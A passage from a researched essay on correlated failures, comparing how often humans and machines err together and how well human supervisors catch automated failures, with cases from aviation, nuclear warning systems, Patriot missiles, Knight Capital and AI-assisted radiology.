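These failures caused disruption and danger, but not mass casualties. The most worrying known consequence was the 40-minute delay to an ambulance in San Francisco, which can be very serious for a patient. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over its 271.3 million miles, 55 of them involving a serious injury or death. On the evidence so far, Waymo's simultaneous failures have caused much less harm than its lower crash rate has prevented.

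By a rough calculation from Waymo's estimate, its cars have about 640 fewer injury crashes a year than human drivers would over the same four million miles a week. A shared failure would cancel that benefit if, on one day a year, it caused about a fifth of a 3,000-car fleet to injure someone. The same calculation gives about 42 fewer serious-injury crashes a year, so a single day on which 42 cars seriously injured or killed someone would cancel that benefit.

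Stopped cars are unlikely to do that much harm while robotaxis are a small share of traffic and human drivers can go around them. A shared fault in braking or steering at speed could do much more. Stalls would also become more dangerous if robotaxis replaced most of a city's cars. A blackout could then leave thousands of them blocking the roads that ambulances and recovery crews need, and the queue for remote help would be longer.

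## Are human errors really independent?

Scharre assumed that people's errors are varied but gave no measurements. Other researchers have often measured large differences between people doing the same task. But there is also evidence that people make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent.

### How much experts disagree

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected studies of expert judgment in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. An organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases separately.

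In one audit, underwriters at an insurance company priced the same policies, and any two of them typically differed by 55 percent. People usually expect a difference of about 10 percent, Kahneman says in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. The trade site Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another $16,700, a gap equal to 55 percent of the average of the two quotes. The company's claims adjusters typically differed by 43 percent on how much to pay for identical claims.

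Judges also vary in the sentences they give. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study in which the average criminal sentence was seven years and two judges chosen at random differed by 3.5 years. In a 1981 study described on a University of Chicago podcast, about 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. They unanimously favoured prison in only three. In one case, the average term was 8.5 years, but at least one judge chose a life sentence.

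strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains the book's three types of noise. Level noise is a difference in people's averages, as when one judge is harsher than another overall. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. Level noise means that one person's errors can be alike even when different people's errors are not. A harsh judge is harsh to everyone who comes before that court, but the judge next door may be lenient.

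Scatter makes it less likely that everyone will be wrong at once, but individual errors still do harm. An insurer that charges one customer too little and another too much may lose money on the first and lose the second to a competitor. A senior executive at the audited company estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Scatter and shared bias

Averaging several people's judgments reduces scatter. USApp's *Book Review* mentions assigning a bench of judges to each case as one way to do this in court. If three judges reached independent views and the court averaged them, the typical gap between two such benches would be about two years instead of 3.5.

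However, averaging does nothing about a bias that all the judges share. If the fair average sentence were six years and judges gave seven, a larger bench would still be a year too harsh. When N people judge independently around a shared bias, the error of their average follows this formula:

Average squared error = bias² + scatter² ÷ N

Scatter here is the standard deviation of individual judgments, which is about 3.1 years if sentences follow a bell curve and two judges differ by 3.5 years on average. A bias of one year then accounts for about 9 percent of the average squared error for a single judge, but about 91 percent for a bench of 100.

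A noise audit compares people's judgments with one another rather than with a correct answer, so it cannot detect a mistake that they all make. If every underwriter in a country underestimates the risk of floods, their quotes may still differ by 55 percent, but nearly all of them could be too low, and every insurer would lose money in the same wet winter. Wide disagreement therefore doesn't show that people's errors are independent.

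Knight and Leveson could check their programmers' answers, so their finding that separately written programs often failed together is better evidence on this point.

### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear risk analysts have long assumed that one human error makes another more likely. Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that the first US reactor safety study, WASH-1400, already made this assumption. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) then set out five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. The final version appeared in 1983, and analysts still use its formulas.

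All five formulas have the same form, as Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*:

P(second error, given the first) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the probability of the second error on its own, and a is the degree of dependence. If the two errors are equally likely on their own, a equals the correlation r used earlier for fleets.

Suppose an operator has a 0.01 probability of misreading a gauge. A colleague who checks the reading would also have a 0.01 probability of getting it wrong if they worked independently. The probability that both get it wrong is 0.01 multiplied by the result of the formula.

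| Dependence | Formula | Colleague's error, given the operator's error | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (a = 0) | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low (a = 1/20) | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate (a = 1/7) | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High (a = 1/2) | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete (a = 1) | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even low dependence between an operator and a colleague checking the work makes a double error about six times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent. With high dependence, the colleague misses about half of the operator's errors, even though they would be right 99 percent of the time working alone.

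An analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two tasks are close together in time, place or purpose, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. They consider it "most unusual" for a checker's errors to be completely independent of the first person's. They also acknowledge negative dependence, as when someone who has just made a mistake takes more care over the next task, but leave it out of the model because they think it is rare in nuclear plants.

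One of their examples is a person checking their own tax return. If the person adds up a column of figures again in the same order, they will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, although a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. By the next day the person will have forgotten the sums, so a second check of the arithmetic is practically independent. But if they misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, they will probably misunderstand it again.

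In another example, a technician calibrates three safety instruments with the same test equipment, and has a 0.01 chance of setting the equipment up wrongly. If that happens, the first instrument seems to need adjusting, so the technician adjusts it. When the second also seems wrong, the technician becomes suspicious and finds the mistake nine times out of ten. Otherwise the technician miscalibrates the second and third as well, so all three end up wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the three errors were independent, each with probability 0.01, the probability of all three would be one in a million.

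The model's weak point is its values of a. Yang and Park observe that these had no documented basis, and that the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available. More than forty years later, the two researchers have begun to estimate them from student operators' mistakes on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent, but they are very uncertain because each depends on only one or two occasions when a student got both actions wrong. The estimates also provide little evidence about whether different operators fail together, because they describe successive errors by one student, and a weak student may fail at several things.

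### Eastern Air Lines flight 855

On the morning of 5 May 1983, a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. Overnight, two mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug in the oil system of each engine. The plug, called a master chip detector, collects metal particles, which are a sign of wear. It needs two ring-shaped seals to keep oil from leaking around it.

According to the *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the mechanics usually collected the detectors from the foreman's office with the seals already on. That night there were none in the cabinet, so one mechanic fetched three from the stockroom. These had no seals, but they came in sealed packages with tags marking them as serviceable. One mechanic fitted detectors to two engines and the other fitted the third. Neither checked for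 seals, although their instructions required them to put new ones on.

They then turned each engine for about 10 seconds to check for leaks and saw none. The airline later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to show.

Less than 20 minutes into the flight, a warning light showed low oil pressure in one engine. The captain shut it down and turned back to Miami. The lights for the other two engines soon came on, and all three oil gauges read zero. The crew told air traffic control that the gauges were probably faulty, because the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". The captain later put the chance at "one in millions".

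Both running engines then failed, five minutes apart. The aircraft descended without power to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down earlier. They landed in Miami on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

The crew's estimate would have been reasonable if the engines had failed independently, but the failures had a shared cause of the kind that the beta factor accounts for. All three detectors came from the same stockroom on the same night, and both mechanics assumed that somebody else had fitted the seals. Eastern had replaced more than 100,000 of these detectors since late 1981 and recorded 12 earlier incidents of oil loss linked to them, or roughly one for every 8,000 replacements. At that rate, the probability of three independent incidents on one flight would be about one in 500 billion.

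Dividing the work between two people did not help, because they had learned the same habit. The general foreman on the night shift did not know of any mechanic who routinely replaced the seals. Neither of the two people doing the work had read a special training notice that Eastern issued after earlier incidents.

All three people in the cockpit also made the same error at first, which was to blame the gauges. The NTSB considered this logical and thought most pilots would probably have done the same. A different crew would have been unlikely to catch the problem sooner, since pilots learn from similar training and experience that a faulty gauge is much more common than all three engines losing oil.

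Eastern's managers had investigated each of the 12 earlier incidents, blamed the individual mechanics, and disciplined or retrained them. They treated the errors as independent, although many had a common source. Three other large US airlines that flew the same engines used essentially the same procedure, and two of them had never shut down an engine in flight because of these detectors. So the same task can produce a shared error in one organisation and hardly any errors in another.

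### Orders, fear and bank runs

Shared habits, parts and instruments were enough to lead the mechanics and pilots of flight 855 into the same mistake without any agreement between them. Orders can align people even more closely. If a commander sends a thousand soldiers to the wrong side of a river, most of them will go there, even if they would have chosen differently on their own.

People can also come to act alike by watching one another, as in a classic bank run. A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits, so it can repay only some customers at short notice. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with equal deposits and enough cash to repay 100 of them today. If each customer independently has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing everything, about 50 will do so on an average day, and the bank will practically never run out.

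Now suppose a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. Customers know that the bank repays people in the order they arrive, so anyone who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to get there first. Hundreds may turn up on the same morning, and the bank can fail even if the rumour was false. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig used a mathematical model to show how a sound bank can fail this way. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day. That bank had made real losses, but the withdrawals came too fast for it to raise money.

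Each customer in a bank run may be acting sensibly, as may each trading program that sells because others are selling, but the customers' decisions are not independent. People are most likely to watch one another during a crisis, which is also when simultaneous failures do the most damage. Comparisons with machines that rely on errors measured on ordinary days may therefore overstate how independent people would be in an emergency.

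The way a society organises banking can change this. Deposit insurance repays customers, up to a limit, if their bank fails, so insured customers have much less reason to rush to withdraw their money when others do. Their decisions become less correlated even though the people and their fears are the same.

### When many people consult one system

People who make their own decisions can start to decide alike if they all take advice from the same machine. Suppose 1,000 fruit growers each decide every evening whether to protect their trees from frost. Each is wrong on 5 percent of nights, independently of the others, so about 50 are wrong on a typical night and practically never more than 100.

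Then they all start using the same forecasting app, which is wrong on only 2 percent of nights. Each grower follows the app 80 percent of the time and otherwise decides alone as before. About ten growers are now wrong on most nights, but about 810 are wrong on the one night in 50 when the app is wrong. The average falls from 50 errors a night to 26, but the worst nights become many times worse.

Every decision in this example still has a person behind it, so counting the people involved would give a false impression of safety. The growers don't have to trust the app blindly either. It makes fewer errors than they do, so each of them is usually right to follow it. (Experiments on automation bias have examined how readily people accept a machine's output when they shouldn't.)

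### Forecasting errors on Metaculus

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Theodor Spiro, May 2026) tested whether this kind of alignment had happened among human forecasters. It used data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events and can later check their estimates against what happened. The site combines these estimates into a community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent estimates.

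Spiro first gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to three language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, but removing the 154 most suspicious questions left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

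Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between individual people's errors was about 0.1 to 0.3. People's errors are thus less correlated than the models', but still far from independent. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging 1,000 people's forecasts reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging five independent forecasts would. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

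The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because every forecaster faces the same outcome, their errors correlate somewhat even if they think independently. If two people forecast coin tosses, and their estimates varied independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86 even though they had no blind spot in common. A fair comparison between people and models would need to measure both the same way on the same questions. The shared tendency to overestimate the chance of yes is clearer evidence of a common mistake.

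Spiro then looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community had tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models both tend to move towards the truth as evidence accumulates, so Spiro adjusted for the eventual outcome. After this adjustment, the community had moved only about 2 percent of the way towards the models, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

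This doesn't show that people are immune. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the data were compatible with a movement of up to about 7 percent. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and a median hardly moves if only a minority of them copy a machine. At the start of February 2023, ChatGPT had been public for only two months and the three models in the study did not exist yet, so forecasters could not have been consulting those models.

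A final test compared biases across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the community's errors closely resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both the community and the models overestimated the probability of yes by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models probably learned these biases from human writing. The resemblance disappeared in the later questions, but that could easily be chance, since there were five topics and only 60 later questions.

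If Spiro is right about where the biases came from, humans had them first. Each community forecast combined at least 20 people's estimates, so independent errors should mostly have cancelled out. The remaining 25-point error suggests that many forecasters were too optimistic about technology at the same time, although this is based on only 16 questions.

### How independent do people need to be?

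People can be less likely than machines to fail all at once even if their errors are partly correlated. Suppose each machine fails with probability 0.001 and the machines always fail together, while each person fails with probability 0.002. If a tenth of each person's failures come from causes that affect everyone, all the people fail together with probability 0.0002, a fifth as often as the machines. If half come from such causes, mass failure is equally likely for people and machines, and the people also make scattered errors.

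The more accurate machines are, the less correlated human failures must be for people to have fewer mass failures than machines. If machines fail a twentieth as often as people, then even if every machine failure is shared, people must share less than 5 percent of their failures to have fewer mass failures. For most jobs, nobody has measured the shared fraction of human failures well enough to say whether it is that low.

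The evidence supports the claim that human errors are partly correlated, but usually less so than the errors of identical copies. This claim is narrower than Scharre's. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among programs written by different people still helped even though their mistakes often coincided, whereas voting among identical copies with the same inputs would not have helped.

The size of the difference depends on how people are organised. Eastern could have reduced the risk to flight 855 by having mechanics service its engines on different nights, so that a leak in one engine could reveal the mistake before they repeated it on the others. A thousand operators with different training and sources of information protect better against mass failure than a thousand who follow one manual, watch the same screen and ask the same AI model for advice.

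## Can a person in the loop catch a machine's failure?

A person can be a useful check on a machine without being more accurate. They may fail on different cases, so that one of them is usually right. They may know something that never reached the machine, such as that a friendly aircraft is on its way home. And if they miss the machine's first mistake, they may still stop it from making the same one again. All of this depends on how well people do when the machine fails, which can be much worse than how well they do in general.

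### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a machine that screens luggage misses 1 percent of dangerous items, and a person who looks at the same images misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, of the dangerous items. The person therefore catches nine-tenths of the machine's misses, despite having ten times its miss rate.

An item that the machine misses may also be hard for a person to see, and the person may look less carefully after the machine has found nothing. If the machine misses 1 percent of items and the person misses 60 percent of those, both miss 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

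An employer would have to test a person on the items that the machine gets wrong to find out how much protection the person gives. The person's ordinary record would not show this. Someone who misses 10 percent of all items, including 60 percent of those the machine misses, still misses about 9.5 percent of the items that the machine finds, and the correlation between the two sets of misses is only about 0.17.

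A person can also overrule a machine that is right. Suppose a machine makes the right decision 99 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40 percent of its errors but wrongly reverses 2 percent of its right decisions. The reviewer removes errors in 0.4 percent of cases and adds them in nearly 2 percent, so the error rate rises from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent. To avoid adding more errors than they remove, the reviewer must wrongly reverse no more than about one in 250 right decisions. This matters less if the person can only pause the machine and a needless pause does little harm.

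A person is more likely to catch a machine's failure when the machine repeats the same mistake. If an operator has to approve each action and misses 60 percent of wrong ones, the machine will carry out 1.5 wrong actions on average before the operator catches one. If 20 operators each watch a machine with the same fault, the chance that all of them miss its first mistake is 0.6 to the 20th power, or about one in 27,000. Somebody will almost certainly notice, and can protect the whole fleet if they are able to stop all 20 machines. But these figures assume that each check is independent of the others. If the fault doesn't show on the screen, all 20 operators will keep missing it.

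### False warnings of nuclear attack

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov relied mostly on context when he rejected a false satellite warning of five American missiles. The system had reported one missile and then four more. Soviet ground radar could not see beyond the horizon, so it could not confirm or rule out an attack in the first minutes. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. He also knew that the satellite system was new and doubted its reliability. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

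American officers had better evidence when their own systems raised false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Staff checked with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes.

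On 3 June 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a failing chip that cost less than a dollar had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, different command posts saw different figures, and the sensors showed no missiles. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

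In both American cases, the staff could consult sensors that did not depend on the faulty equipment, but Petrov could rely only on his judgment.

These episodes show that people can stop a machine's error from becoming a catastrophe, but they are poor evidence of how reliably people do so. Every warning of a large nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without thinking would have been right every time. The surviving record also favors successes, because if someone had believed one of these warnings, there might be nobody left to study the case.

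### Rescues on ordinary flights

Airlines provide many more cases. Trained observers sometimes sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record the problems that crews face. Using these records, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots, found that aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20 percent of flights. Crews had also coped with malfunctions in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, while malfunctions were a factor in only 15 percent of the accidents.

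Some malfunctions come from the automation itself. In 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false data to the flight control computers, which pitched the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. More than 100 people were hurt. The crew could not prevent the injuries, but they limited the harm by regaining control each time and landing safely.

Accident records leave out most of these rescues. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this omission with a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald solved during the Second World War. Wald realised that bombers needed armour where the returning ones had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Air accident investigators have the opposite gap in their data, since they rarely see the flights that crews saved. Pilots and controllers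 told Holbrook and colleagues that they seldom report coping with a problem, because they consider it part of the job.

In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the pilots' union ALPA tried to estimate the unseen number of malfunctions that pilots manage for every accident. From 2007 to 2016, airlines completed about 629,000 jet flights per accident. If pilots manage a malfunction on 20 percent of flights, they intervene about 126,000 times per accident. ALPA's figure is more than 157,000 interventions for each accident to which human error contributed, which follows if human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents.

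The calculation assumes that pilots had to correct every malfunction to keep the flight safe. But many malfunctions are minor, and some of those flights would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. The true number of rescues is therefore probably much smaller, but nobody knows by how much. NASA's *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* notes that there is little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews avert. That is why NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration tested crews in a Boeing 737 simulator.

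### One fault and three crews

Crews of the Boeing 737 MAX responded very differently to the same fault. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia handled an automation failure with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the motor that the software was using and flew on to Jakarta. Their maintenance report left out the most alarming symptom and the step that had solved the problem. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft and did not find the solution, and all 189 people on board died.

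Boeing and the regulator then told pilots how to respond. About four months later, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They switched the motor back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports the official finding that the pilots responded differently on the three flights, and that none of their responses matched what Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. One flight was saved because its crew responded differently from the others. That first crew's discovery could have saved the other two flights if it had reached every crew in a form they could use under pressure.

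### Why watching is harder than doing

Unlike pilots, who have plenty to do, many supervisors of automated systems do almost nothing until a failure occurs. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this makes them less able to help. She wrote mainly about factories and power plants, where operators had begun to watch computers run processes they used to control themselves.

One difficulty is staying attentive. Experiments dating back to the 1940s found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

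Operators also lose skills that they don't use. An experienced operator makes a few smooth adjustments, whereas someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. They may then be unable to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they misjudged their last adjustment. People usually take over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, and by then they are out of practice. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by controlling the process by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

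Operators need time to learn the current state of a plant. Those who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time. The computer may also have compensated for the fault, hiding it until it became too large to control.

A company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the computer's calculations in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why it should be good enough to tell when the computer is wrong.

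Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, has summarised later research as an "automation conundrum": the more reliable an automated system is and the more it does, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully. Suppose a machine fails in 1 percent of cases and its operator catches 90 percent of those failures, leaving uncaught failures in 0.1 percent of cases. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable but the operator relaxes and catches only 20 percent of failures, 0.08 percent of cases still end in an uncaught failure, just a fifth fewer than before. Had the operator stayed as alert, the figure would have fallen to 0.01 percent.

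People are also bad at judging how much they have missed. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a survey in which 46 percent of Tesla drivers thought Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, while 45 percent said it made them more complacent. She argues that AI is harder to supervise than older automation, partly because users cannot see what a model bases its decisions on. Updates can also change the model's behaviour without users noticing, so an update to a fleet can make every supervisor's experience out of date on the same day.

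### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft with people in or on the loop. On 22 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew had little other information. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not get through. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through another battery.

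Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check the system's decisions. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself. The missile flew towards the nonexistent target, hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

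John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, thinks the officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Brookings cites a different account, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it against other information. On either account, the person between the computer and the missile made no independent judgment.

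In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. Even if the computer had correctly identified 99.99 percent of the friendly flights, it would have mistaken about four for missiles. Alongside the nine real attacks, that would have made nearly a third of its warnings false. The Army had trained its crews to trust the system, largely because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

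Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper. The Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people instead of preparing them to question the computer. It has since added oversight and taught crews to query the system's classifications, and it now requires them to engage aircraft in manual mode. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

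More human control also had a drawback. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can hit before the Air Force approves a launch, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.

A sceptical crew can make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that is correct. The US Navy trained the crews of its similar Aegis system to rely on their own judgment. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when Aegis tracked a climbing aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board.

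### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in an order the following year. Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician had missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When trading opened, that server started sending orders without keeping track of how many shares it had already traded. Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

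Staff had a chance to catch the error before the market opened, because the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it. But the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Once trading began, the staff could see that something was wrong but did not know what. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those seven then began to run the old function too, which raised the number of faulty servers from one to eight.

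An operator who has a safe way to stop a machine doesn't need to diagnose the fault first. Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, much longer than pilots usually get in an emergency, but they looked for the cause while the system kept trading and losing about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the losses, although Knight would have let down its customers for the morning and been left with a large unwanted holding of shares.

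### Experiments with doctors

Accidents cannot show how often people catch a machine's errors, because nobody records every chance they had to catch one. In an experiment, researchers can choose when the machine is wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch. Many of the best experiments have used medical images, since doctors can read the same images with and without the machine's help.

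In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton tested a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty specialists read 60 sets of images with the program's marks, and another 19 read the same sets without them. Half the sets came from women with cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the program had missed or marked in the wrong place. In the sets where the program had marked nothing, specialists who saw its output found 21 percent of the cancers, compared with 46 percent for those who did not.

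Readers working alone missed 54 percent of these cancers, and readers who saw the program's output missed 79 percent. The experiment thus separates two reasons a person may miss the same cases as a machine: some cases are hard for both, and people search less carefully where the machine has found nothing. The sample exaggerates how often both miss a cancer, because the program missed far fewer cancers in practice.

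A later analysis by the same group found that such a program could help some readers and hinder others. It used data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. Support raised the detection of easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discerning readers, but lowered the detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six most discerning. An average over all readers and cases would have hidden this drop among the readers most likely to catch cancers the program missed.

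Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
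| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still made the wrong choice more than half the time. The study compared results on different mammograms, not results with and without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused.

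Chatbots can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. Even so, the half who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors whose advice had no such errors.

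But doctors and AI can also work well together. A Swedish trial assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system estimated the risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, and needed 44 percent fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that appeared before the next screening and found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that AI caused radiologists to miss more cancers.

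This trial used a real system that was usually right, whereas the experiments on wrong advice focused on cases where the machine failed. Average results can therefore improve even if people perform poorly when the machine fails. If an update made the AI system miss a certain type of tumour in every hospital, we could not tell from the trial how many radiologists would notice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people were better at the task, but to do worse than AI alone when the AI was better. This is likely because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while less capable people often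 overrule its correct decisions.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so adding a person may now lower average accuracy more often. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare failure of a whole fleet. A supervisor who causes a few scattered errors every week could still be worth having if they prevent a thousand simultaneous ones.

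To catch a machine's failure, the supervisor must still be able to do the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients might explain part of the drop.

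If the loss of skill is real, it makes human errors more correlated. Doctors who rely on the same system get out of practice at the same time. When the system fails, doctors in every hospital that uses it are more likely to miss what it would have found.

### What a supervisor needs

Bainbridge argues that people can shut down a process if it can safely continue for several minutes while they work out what is happening, but that the response must be automatic if a failure becomes dangerous within seconds. If no automatic response is reliable enough, she says, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with a few actions they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

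A person checking a machine also needs information that doesn't come from that machine. US officers in 1979 and 1980 had separate sensors, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information except what its own computer provided. Even people with good evidence may misuse it after seeing the machine's answer. Endsley describes people starting from a recommendation and looking for facts that support it. Having reviewers record an opinion before they see the answer avoids this, but takes about as much work as doing the whole task by hand.

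Operators need to practise the kinds of case that go wrong. Hawley criticises Patriot training for rewarding crews who completed routine drills correctly, which made them as brittle as the software. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes an experiment that tested 16 airline pilots' memory of emergency steps without warning. The pilots had trouble identifying failures and made mistakes recalling the steps, even though they were sitting calmly in front of a cockpit poster. Airline pilots normally review these steps only before a check every six or 12 months.

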